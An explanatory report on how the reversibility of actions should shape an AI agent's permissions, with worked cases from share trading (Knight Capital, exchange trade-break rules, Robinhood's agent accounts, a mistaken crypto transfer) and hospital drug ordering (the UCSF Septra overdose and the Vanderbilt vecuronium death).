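# Matching AI agent permissions to the reversibility of actions in trading, clinical ordering and plant control

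## What it means for an action to be reversible

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on other systems. Depending on its tools, it can buy shares, enter a drug order in a hospital's records or change the rate at which a pump feeds a chemical reactor. Whoever connects the agent to these systems has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. That decision depends partly on reversibility, meaning how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action that turns out to be wrong.

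Actions differ greatly in how far they can be reversed, even when the mistake is the same. Suppose an agent misplaces a decimal point in three settings. Correcting the number takes a few seconds in each, but that doesn't undo the effects. In trading, the agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, and the firm can sell the extra 9,000, probably for a little more or a little less than it paid. In a hospital, it orders ten times the intended dose of an anaesthetic for a child, and a nurse injects it. Staff can only support the child's breathing and circulation while the body clears the drug. In a plant, it sets a reactor's feed pump to ten times the intended rate. The reactor now holds too much reactive material and is heating up, and turning the pump back down takes none of that material out.

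People make such slips too. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* includes an analysis of 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Six involved a misplaced decimal point in the order or the pump settings, and in five of those the drug ran in at ten times the intended rate. McDonald (2022) points out in *Limiting Reactive Feeds By Inherently Safe Design Methodology* that automatic and manual control of a feed in a chemical plant can both fail in ways that suddenly send far too much reactant into the vessel.

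### The working terms

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The definition above follows the AI company Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted as an agent any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. This definition is useful because it focuses on the tools, which determine what the agent can damage.

A permission level determines whether an agent may take a given kind of action alone, take it after a person confirms, only propose it, or not touch it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a related scale of human involvement. It ranges from a person directing and approving every step to a person merely observing, who may audit the work afterwards. IMDA's scale applies to a deployment as a whole, while a permission level applies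 to a single kind of action. The same agent might therefore read a patient's chart alone, propose a prescription and have no access to the controls of an infusion pump.

A confirmation step requires a person to approve a specific action before it runs. IMDA recommends these steps for irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and, separately, for high-stakes actions. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA revised its agentic AI framework on 20 May 2026, adding case studies and practices on matters such as automation bias (people's tendency to over-trust machines).

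Rollback is the planned procedure for returning a system to an earlier or acceptable state after a mistake. The term can be confusing when applied to agents, and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) resolves the confusion by splitting the state into two layers. The first is the agent's own context, meaning its instructions, observations and reasoning so far, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point. The second is the outside world, which the agent's actions have changed. If an operator restarts an agent from a point saved before it placed an order, the agent will have no record of the order, but the order will still stand.

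### Restoration, compensation and neither

An action is reversible if someone with the authority can fully restore the prior state. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a second action can offset it, leaving a known and bounded loss. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the prior state or acceptably compensate for the action.

These distinctions grew out of database engineering. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, separated "protected" actions, which a computer system can undo if a task fails halfway, from "real" ones, such as operating cash dispensers and airplane wings, which it cannot. To undo a protected action, the system needs a log of what was there before. Gray wrote that once a transaction has gone through, only a further transaction can alter its effects. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays the difference. Bookkeepers had long worked this way,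 correcting an error with a new entry and leaving the old one on the page. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, applied this kind of compensation to long tasks by breaking each one into a sequence of smaller transactions. If the sequence could not finish, the database ran compensating transactions to amend the part already done.

In the examples Zhai and colleagues give for agents, creating a file can be reversed exactly by deleting it, and a ticket booking can be cancelled for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic, however, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and IMDA also classes sending communications as irreversible. Both classifications can be right, because the effect of a correction depends on what the email said, so the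 tool name "send email" is not enough to classify the action. A correction repairs nearly all the harm from a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's medical history.

What full restoration demands is stricter than the presence of an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who sort agents' tool calls into five classes by how recoverable they are, set three conditions:

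- Something must have recorded the prior state in full, either a version history or a copy made before the action.
- The actor must already have the authority to write that state back, without waiting for another person.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A drug order that sits unread in the hospital's system can meet all three conditions until a pharmacist prepares the syringe. An executed share purchase fails the authority condition because the buyer cannot void it alone. It also fails because the seller has given up the shares and may have traded with the proceeds. A good log meets the recording condition but does not guarantee the other two. The plant's instruments may have recorded every temperature and flow in the reactor before the mistake, but nobody can restore a vessel's temperature the way a program restores a value in a file.

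The authority condition can be read broadly, so that an action counts as reversible if a person with sufficient authority can restore the earlier state, even though the agent cannot. For setting permissions, the narrower reading of Waghmare and Sufi is safer, because recovery that depends on an exchange official or a night-shift pharmacist also depends on that person being available and agreeing.

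Even a restoration that meets its conditions can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved copy of the whole file. In all four versions of the test, this brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A procedure that merged the changes removed the program's edit and kept the later one, but it left the file unchanged when both edits fell on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the program had created also deleted a row that someone had added since, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. The tests were small and chosen to expose such failures, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show that restoring the earlier state is the wrong goal once other people have made changes. A hospital that reset a patient's medication list to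 its state an hour ago would drop whatever a doctor had added in that hour.

The test for compensation is whether the remaining loss is known and bounded. Having a refund command or a cancellation form does not establish this. A firm selling 9,000 surplus shares in a heavily traded company can estimate its loss in advance, but the same sale in a thinly traded company may push the price down as it proceeds. People who rely on an undo function need to see such differences before they use it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface for agents that operate ordinary software, in which a rollback dialog previews the steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. The dialog is meant to prevent what the paper calls "the dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

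### The undo window and the detection lag

The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse it or compensate for it. The detection lag is the time it takes a person or system to notice a mistaken action. An action is reversible in practice only if the lag is shorter than the window, with enough time left to carry out the correction.

A firm can cancel a share order until it executes, leaving no trade to undo, but for a large, heavily traded company that period may last less than a second. After execution, a member of IEX, a US stock exchange, has thirty minutes to request a review under the exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, and an official generally decides within thirty minutes of receiving the complaint. But during regular trading hours the exchange will not review most trades that took place inside the price bands set under the market's volatility rules.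 A wrong quantity at a normal price therefore generally stands, even if the firm complains in the first minute. The firm can then only compensate for the error by selling the surplus shares. No rule sets a deadline for doing this, but the cost changes with the share price. A firm that notices after two minutes faces a small and fairly predictable loss, while one that finds the extra shares when it reconciles its accounts in the evening has been exposed to price changes all day.

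The drug order stays reversible for longer at first. Until a nurse gives the drug, a doctor, a pharmacist or the nurse can stop the order the agent entered without any effect on the patient. An injection then becomes irreversible within seconds. An infusion becomes irreversible gradually, because stopping the pump prevents the rest of the dose from entering the patient but doesn't remove what has already run in.

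Detection is the weak point in correcting medication errors. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed fifteen teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin. Of 180 drug administrations, 52 were wrong when they reached the simulated patient, and staff noticed only two of those afterwards. One was a tenfold overdose, 320 mg of the anaesthetic thiopentone instead of 32 mg, given because a nurse read another drug's dose from the line above. The study simulated emergencies at a single hospital, and staff on calmer wards may do better. However, records of real errors with cytotoxic drugs, the cell-killing drugs used to treat cancer, suggest the same problem. In *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, 25 of 60 errors began when a doctor prescribed or transcribed the order. All 25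 reached the patient and were found only through an adverse reaction or a later discovery. Sometimes that discovery came after the first dose of a course, when the doctor could still correct the remaining doses, so a single order can be partly reversible.

In the reactor, physics determines how long a feed error remains reversible. Operators often feed one reactant slowly into a vessel that already holds the others, so that cooling can keep pace with the heat of the reaction. At ten times the feed rate, cooling may not keep up. As the European Commission Joint Research Centre explains, heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly. Early on, someone who closes the feed valve and keeps the cooling at full power may lose only the batch. Later, the material already in the vessel produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and closing the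 valve no longer stops the temperature rise. *Process Safety Time*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, defines its title term as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. A thermometer may register the fault almost at once, but the alarm, the operator's reading of it, the decision and the travel of the valve all use up part of that period.

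How long an error takes to detect and how long the action can still be undone depend partly on how the system is designed. For example, a trading firm can make its orders more reversible, without any change to the exchange's rules, by holding each order briefly while a second program compares its size with the usual size.

### Why reversibility is not severity

Severity is how much harm an action does, and it varies independently of whether anyone can undo the action. An agent that sends a client a routine meeting reminder cannot take it back, but the reminder is harmless. Pausing an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that supports blood pressure, can be far more severe. A second command restarts the infusion and returns the pump to its earlier state, but the patient may have been gravely harmed in the minutes between.

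The pause was reversible if the state to be restored covers only the pump, but not if it includes the patient, whom nobody restored. Waghmare and Sufi apply their classes to an action's consequences as well as to the object it leaves behind, so they would rate the pause as less reversible than the pump's controls suggest. They still warn that compensable actions can cause serious harm before the compensation arrives, and they do not use reversibility as a substitute for severity or for field-specific limits. IMDA similarly treats reversibility as one factor in the impact of an agent's mistakes, along with others such as how much error the field tolerates and what data the agent can reach. The likelihood of a mistake is a separate matter and depends on factors such as the complexity of the task.

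The assessment should also cover inaction, because doing nothing can be irreversible too. Withholding permission from an agent is therefore a safe default only where waiting is safe. Appelbaum and colleagues counted unjustified delays as medication errors. In their simulations, five injections contained the right dose but came late, and the expert panel rated two of the delays moderate and one severe. In a plant, the process safety time is the time until harm occurs if the protection fails to act, and it can run out while a request for confirmation goes unanswered.

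### One permission, thousands of calls

A firm that lets an agent trade without a person approving each order approves in advance every trade of that kind the agent will make, including those it makes before anyone notices a problem. If the agent places an order every five seconds and repeats the same error for twenty minutes before someone notices, it will have placed 240 bad orders. Offsetting all of them may be expensive even if each one is cheap to offset.

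Reviewing every step is impractical at that volume. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and said one likely reason is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Even a small share of irreversible actions also adds up. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the calls in its own traffic were irreversible, and at that rate an agent that makes a thousand calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily.

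Tool calls also build on one another. Zhai and colleagues show that when a user's wishes change partway through a task, the agent has to return to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new wishes and redo the work from there. A better planner cannot remove the need to compensate for what the agent has already done. That need shrinks only if someone changes the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

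## How far a trade can be undone

A share order passes through several stages between the agent's decision and the final exchange of shares for money, and there are fewer ways to undo it as it moves through them. The example throughout is the agent that buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000.

### From order to settlement

An order can be stopped at no cost before it leaves the broker, and some brokers let an agent simulate an order before placing it. *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, lists a command that simulates a share order and returns warnings, and a separate command that places the order. A simulation can show that an order exceeds the cash in the account, but it is less likely to catch an affordable order for 10,000 shares that the customer never wanted.

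Once an order reaches an exchange, the time left to cancel it depends on its type. A market order, which accepts the best price available, usually executes at once during trading hours. A limit order sets the worst price the buyer will accept, so it may wait for hours if the market hasn't reached that price. An agent that uses limit orders, or queues its orders overnight for the next morning, gives a person much more time to check them, but some may never execute. Cancelling an order doesn't reverse the part already executed. Citigroup had sold about $1.4 billion of European shares by the time its trader cancelled a mistaken basket order in 2022.

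After execution, the firm can make an offsetting trade by selling the surplus, and the loss is simple to write down:

loss = surplus shares × (purchase price − resale price) + fees

If the agent paid $50.02 a share and the firm sells the extra 9,000 shares at $49.98, the mistake costs $360 plus fees. Waiting to sell exposes the firm to price changes. Over short periods share prices move more or less at random, and the typical size of a move grows with the square root of the time elapsed. A share with a volatility of 30% a year typically moves about 1.9% in a day, so the surplus, worth about $450,000, would typically gain or lose about $8,500 over a full trading day but only about $600 over two minutes. Both estimates assume that selling the 9,000 shares does not itself push the price down and that the company announces nothing important in the meantime.

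A trade settles when the shares and the money change hands. Since May 2024, most US share trades have settled one business day after the trade. A buyer can sell surplus shares before settlement, so settlement makes little difference to an offsetting trade, but it can rule out cancellation. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, uses its rule *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* to cancel mistaken trades made away from the exchanges. If a series of trades, perhaps over several days, rests on the same badly wrong information about a security's issuance, a FINRA officer must void them all except those that have reached their settlement date.

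### When an exchange breaks a trade

Breaking a trade voids it, so the buyer owes no money and the seller owes no shares. It comes closer than any other market remedy to fully restoring the situation before the trade.

US exchanges have made it harder to obtain. In 2022 they moved to make a long-running pilot version of the rule permanent and to narrow its use, as one exchange's filing, published by the SEC (2022), set out. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator.) The resulting rule is much the same at IEX and every other US stock exchange. The price bands move with each stock's recent price and block trades too far above or below it. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026), a notice from the Texas Stock Exchange, lists the few cases in which the exchange will still review a trade made during regular hours:

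- the stock is not covered by the bands, or the bands were unavailable at the time;
- a fault in the exchange's own systems let the trade through outside the bands;
- the trade took place after the stock's main exchange had halted trading;
- the reference price was itself wrong, for instance after a new issue or a corporate action such as a share split.

A bug in the buyer's software is not on the list. FINRA does make some allowance for a broker's own technical failure in off-exchange trades, but only if the trade fell outside the bands and the broker certifies that the failure was genuine.

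Where a review is available, the test is how far the disputed trade's price was from a reference price, normally the price of the last trade before it. The thresholds in FINRA's rule are listed below. The regular-hours figures apply to stocks outside the band system.

| Price of the stock, or size of the event | Regular hours | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
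| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

An agent that trades at night can lose a lot of money and have no right to cancel the trade. For example, if it buys a $60 share at $63, the trade stands even though the agent overpaid by 5%.

The last two rows matter most for automated trading. An isolated purchase of a $60 share during regular hours qualifies for cancellation at 3%, but the threshold is ten times as high when the purchase belongs to an event involving twenty or more securities, so larger errors are harder to cancel. FINRA reasons that such an event may affect so many trades that they need to be final immediately to keep the market orderly. For example, a dealer who sold to the mistaken buyer may have bought replacement shares seconds later. Cancelling the first trade would then shift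 the loss to the dealer, who would be left holding unwanted shares.

FINRA's officers have much the same thirty-minute deadline as IEX's and, even in extraordinary circumstances, must act by the start of trading the next day. A party harmed by the decision can usually appeal, but not if FINRA made the ruling jointly with other market operators. Until the officer has ruled and any appeal has ended, the buying firm doesn't know whether it owns the shares. If it sells them and the exchange then cancels the purchase, it will have sold shares it doesn't own.

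### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but this is the best-documented case of a program repeating a compensable mistake faster than people can understand it. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

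The router received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until each parent was filled. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, because the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start a programme for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was filled, and nobody had tested the function afterwards. During the July installation a technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

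From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who understood the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to take the eighth server out of service before it sent any bad orders. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

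When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Senior staff saw the positions building up at the open. The trades were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind as volume rose. The account also held positions from several other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Finding out which action to reverse took far longer than noticing the problem, and the router kept trading in the meantime.

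Knight then attempted a rollback, an obvious response to trouble soon after a software release. Its technicians were looking for the fault in a live system, without a written procedure for such an incident, and they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Only the new code gave the flag its new, harmless meaning. Power Peg was still present on those servers, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so new orders set off Power Peg there too.

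The earlier version of the software had been safe because no orders carried the flag for this purpose before the release. The rollback restored that version while flagged orders were still arriving. The technicians would have had to stop those orders or disconnect the router first. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

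In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 executions a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million on these positions, which was about 7% of their combined value and an average of around $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

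Seven per cent is not an extraordinary price for closing a large position quickly, and almost any one of the 4 million executions could have been offset cheaply. But the total loss was large enough to give Knight trouble meeting regulators' capital requirements for brokers. A cap on the size of each order would have done little to prevent this without a cap on their combined size.

Offsetting trades also corrected only Knight's own holdings. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Other investors who traded during those minutes got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and kept them. Many of the orders also broke the rules on short selling (selling shares one does not own), because Knight had not marked them correctly or arranged to borrow the shares. Buying the shares back later did not undo the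 violation. Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

Knight had received a smaller warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks left test data in use after a weekend exercise and produced automated price quotes from it on Monday morning. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

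### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Charette reported the next day, in *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, that the NYSE had cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight's error involved 154 stocks, so it was subject to the 30% threshold that US exchanges had adopted for events covering twenty or more securities after the market-wide "flash crash" of 2010. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, but few stocks moved far enough from their reference prices to qualify for cancellation.

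The rule took no account of whether Knight had meant to trade. The people who sold to Knight had offered real shares at prices that its router accepted, and they could not have known that the router was malfunctioning. If exchanges cancelled trades whenever one side's software had a bug, nobody could rely on a completed trade until the other side had checked its systems. Knight would probably fare no better under today's rule, because an exchange has no grounds to review trades at prices inside the bands, however many orders a faulty router sends.

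The outcome was different on 24 January 2023, when the NYSE itself was at fault. A manual error involving its backup system prevented opening auctions in many of its listed stocks. An opening auction gathers the waiting orders and sets a single price to start the day's trading, and the price bands are normally based on that price. Without the auctions, some well-known shares opened far from their previous prices and swung sharply within minutes. The exchange cancelled more than 4,000 trades in over 250 stocks.

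That was far fewer executions than Knight's 4 million, but in over 250 stocks instead of six. The key difference was that Knight's prices counted as genuine under the rules, whereas in 2023 the process that should have produced the prices had not run. A firm deciding what its agent may do should therefore treat cancellation by an exchange as help it may receive after a failure of the market's own systems, and should not rely on it to undo the agent's mistakes.

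### A transfer with no stages

A transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, has no counterpart to most of these steps. The sender signs an instruction, the network confirms it within seconds or minutes, and payment and settlement happen at the same time. No exchange official can void the transfer, and there is no later settlement date. A sender who gives tokens away cannot make an offsetting trade either, because they received nothing to sell. Usually, the tokens come back only if the recipient chooses to return them. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and in 2016 most of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite its ledger after a large theft, but a sender cannot count on such help after an ordinary mistake.

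In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde made such a mistake. Nik Pash, an employee of OpenAI, had built it to manage and hand out its own memecoin, a token whose value rests mainly on its popularity online. A user on the social network X asked it for 4 SOL, a widely traded cryptocurrency. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000, its entire holding and around 5% of all tokens in existence.

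Both accounts report that the agent accidentally gave away everything it had, and neither reports that anyone recovered it. The number of tokens sent is the most certain figure because the blockchain records it publicly. The intended number is less certain because the blockchain doesn't record it, although a factor of exactly 1,000 between the two numbers suggests a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of units.

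Sources disagree on the value and cause of the transfer. Sikder puts the tokens at roughly $250,000 and attributes the transfer to a technical error. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an incident database entry, gives $441,000 and lists the cause as the agent's misreading of a request for a small donation. Neither settles the question, because the database labels its summary as AI-generated and Sikder's account is second-hand. The cause matters for prevention because a check on the amount would catch a unit error whatever the agent had understood, while better instructions might help only with a misreading.

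Both valuations multiply the number of tokens by a market price, but few buyers would have paid that price for so many. The recipient reportedly raised only about $40,000 by selling them, which is 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher. A recipient who wanted to undo the transfer after selling could hand over the proceeds, but buying back 5% of the supply in such a thin market would probably cost much more than the sale raised.

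### What retail brokers let agents do

Agents now trade shares for ordinary customers too. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The agent can spend only the money the customer puts into that account. The customer receives a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At first the agent could place only "long" orders for shares, so it could buy shares and sell those it held, but could not sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall in price.

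In late September Robinhood added agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to its own app, for all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes a confirmation step, on by default, in which the customer reviews each trade before the agent places it. If the customer switches it off, the agent trades without this review. The comparison site Finder notes that Robinhood was still rolling out the approval feature for outside agents, and reports about 200,000 agentic accounts that have together traded more than $1.6 billion.

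By then agents could also trade options and cryptocurrency, but according to Finder they cannot transfer cryptocurrency out, lend it or stake it (lock it up to earn a return). An agent can therefore buy the wrong token and sell it again at a loss, but it cannot transfer tokens away as Lobstar Wilde did. Of all the controls described here, this one follows reversibility most closely, because the broker allows trades that a second trade can offset but blocks irreversible transfers.

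The separate account caps the loss at roughly what the customer has deposited, provided that the agent cannot borrow, but it does not make individual trades easier to undo. It also does not limit the agent to reading that account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that a connected agent can see balances, positions, order histories and account numbers across all of the customer's accounts. Disconnecting the agent does not retrieve any details already sent to the company that runs the AI model.

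The disconnect button has a similar limit for trades. It stops new orders, but the customer keeps any trade that has already executed. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees testing the in-app agent, disabling the agent does not cancel or unwind any order the broker has already received, and the broker has no obligation to do so. The agreement also allows automations to run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time, so an automation that repeated a mistaken trade every minute from market open to close would place at least 390 trades. The customer contract may differ in its details, but the public documents are consistent with these terms. The Robinhood overview warns that agents may be hard to monitor or stop in real time and that the customer assumes all risk for their trades.

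It is not settled whether a broker can assign the risk in this way. On 23 June 2026, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues sent the SEC thirteen questions, with answers due by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had approved or given guidance on the launch, and whether it had required safeguards such as order-size limits, trade approvals, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own legal duties, and what liability the agents' developers bear. Other questions concerned false or manipulated information, and the possibility that many agents trained on similar data would trade the same way at once. If many agents sold at once, reversing a purchase could cost more, because an offsetting sale is cheap only while other people are willing to buy.

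The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds brokers that its existing rules are meant to be technology-neutral and still apply when they use AI. None of the thirteen questions is about who should be able to reverse an agent's mistaken trade, or how quickly. The closest they come is mentioning a dispute process, which could decide who pays for a trade but would not by itself undo it.

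## How far a clinical order can be taken back

Staff can cancel a drug order without affecting the patient until someone gives the drug. Afterwards, their options depend largely on how quickly the body clears the drug and whether an antidote exists.

### From the order to the bedside

In a hospital, a doctor enters a drug order in the electronic record, where software compares it with the patient's weight, allergies and other drugs. A pharmacist then reviews it. The pharmacy, or a locked dispensing cabinet on the ward, supplies the drug, and a nurse scans the barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband before giving it. Each of these people can stop the order before the drug reaches the patient, with only slightly more waste at the later steps. For example, the pharmacy may have to throw away a bag of chemotherapy it has already mixed.

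Staff are also more likely to catch a mistake that happens early. In *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (1995), Bates and colleagues studied 4,031 adult admissions to two Boston hospitals. Among errors that harmed patients or could have, staff intercepted 48% of those made in ordering and none of those made in giving the drug. The percentages are out of date because hospitals have since added electronic ordering and barcodes, but the gap still has the same cause. A pharmacist and a nurse can each catch a wrong order before it reaches the patient, but no one is left to catch a mistake the nurse makes in giving the drug. Staff are therefore more likely to catch the mistakes of an agent that enters orders than those of one that controls an infusion pump.

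Cancelling is less certain outside the hospital, because stopping a drug in the clinic's record does not necessarily stop it at the pharmacy. Allen and Sequist (2012), in *Pharmacy Dispensing of Electronically Discontinued Medications*, found that pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of 83,902 drugs (1.5%) after clinicians had discontinued them electronically. Many pharmacies now accept electronic cancellation messages, but these work only if the software at both ends supports them. The patient may also already have weeks of tablets at home. Anyone who gives an agent a tool for sending prescriptions should check whether the agent also has a tool for cancelling them at the pharmacy.

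### After the dose

For a short time after a patient swallows a drug, some of it is still in the stomach. Activated charcoal can bind part of it there, but works best if given within about an hour. There is no such period after an injection into a vein, because the drug goes directly into the blood.

Once the drug is in the blood, the wait depends on its half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. For most drugs at ordinary doses, the body removes the same fraction in each half-life:

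amount left after time t = starting amount × (1/2)^(t / half-life)

If a patient receives k times the intended dose, the drug level takes log₂(k) half-lives to fall to the initial level from a correct dose. A tenfold overdose takes 3.3 half-lives, which is less than seven hours if the half-life is two hours and more than three days if it is a day. A very large overdose may take longer, because it can overwhelm the enzymes or damage the kidneys that clear the drug. The effect can also outlast the drug. Aspirin itself has a half-life of well under an hour, but it permanently disables the platelets it reaches, and the body needs a week or more to replace them.

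An antidote can shorten the wait, but few drugs have one that works within minutes. Staff have different options for each of the three mistakes below.

| Mistake | What staff can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too much morphine into a vein | Give naloxone, which blocks the opioid within minutes | Full recovery if someone notices before breathing stops for long |
| Too much of the anaesthetic propofol | No antidote exists; staff ventilate the patient and support blood pressure | Usually recovery, if support starts within minutes |
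| The cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid instead of a vein | No antidote exists, and support does not stop the nerve damage; washing out the spinal fluid at once has saved a few patients | Almost always death |

A patient given naloxone for a morphine overdose still needs monitoring, because naloxone has a half-life of roughly an hour, against two or three hours for morphine. After a tenfold overdose, the morphine level takes about seven to ten hours to fall to the intended level, so a patient who wakes up after naloxone can stop breathing again later. An overdose with a good antidote is therefore compensable on a monitored ward but may be irreversible in an unmonitored side room.

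Other clinical orders also can't be fully reversed after a certain point. Staff can cancel a CT scan before it starts, but they can't undo the radiation exposure afterwards. Leaving out a low-risk blood test can also have permanent effects. If staff don't draw a blood culture before antibiotics start, a later one may not grow the bacteria that caused the infection. After a mistaken discharge, the hospital can ask the patient to return, but it has already stopped monitoring them and may have given their bed to someone else.

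### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In July 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) medical center for a routine bowel examination. He normally took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day, but that evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets at once. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, interviewed the staff and the family for *The Digital Doctor* (2015), which traces the order through each check.

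The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to prescribe by weight for children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. A tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient used to set the dose. Because the two figures differed by more than 5%, policy did not let the pharmacist simply supply one tablet, so he texted the doctor and asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg.

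The prescriber typed 160, but the unit on the screen was still milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight of 38.6 kilograms and calculated a dose of 38½ tablets. She dismissed the overdose warning, which looked much like the many trivial ones. The pharmacist also saw a warning, but he approved the order because he thought it was the correction he had requested. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse, who usually worked on another ward, thought the number was strange, but her scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order.

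The scanner correctly matched the tablets to the order, but it could not check the order against what the doctor had meant. The robot also filled the order as written. Only the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse could have compared the dose with what a boy of that size needed, and each had some reason to trust an earlier step. The hospital had also chosen not to set maximum doses in the software, partly because its specialists sometimes prescribe unusual amounts. The pharmacist's request was correct under the policy, but the attempt to remove a 17% discrepancy led to a dose nearly 39 times the intended one.

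The boy took the tablets at about nine in the evening, and nobody noticed the mistake for six hours. Then he complained of feeling numb all over, and a doctor looking for the cause read through his list of medicines. Staff at the poison control centre had never heard of an accidental antibiotic overdose of this size and could advise little more than close monitoring. By the formula above, 38½ times the intended dose takes 5.3 half-lives to fall to the intended level, or about two days for the drugs in Septra. The boy later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but hospital staff revived him and he recovered.

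### The cabinet override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. Inspectors for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of US hospital care, examined the case in late 2018, and their report is the main official account.

The patient, who was recovering from a bleed in the head, was anxious about lying in a scanner. A doctor ordered midazolam, a sedative also sold as Versed, and a pharmacist approved the order. The nurse typed "VE" into a dispensing cabinet, which found nothing under the patient's name because it listed the drug as midazolam. She used the override, a function that releases drugs a pharmacist has not approved for that patient, typed "VE" again and took the first match, vecuronium.

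Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and does not sedate. It comes as a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, while midazolam is already liquid. The cap of the vecuronium vial also carries a warning that the drug causes paralysis. The nurse missed these signs, injected the drug and left. Nobody was monitoring the patient, and up to half an hour may have passed before staff found her unresponsive. They restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died the next day.

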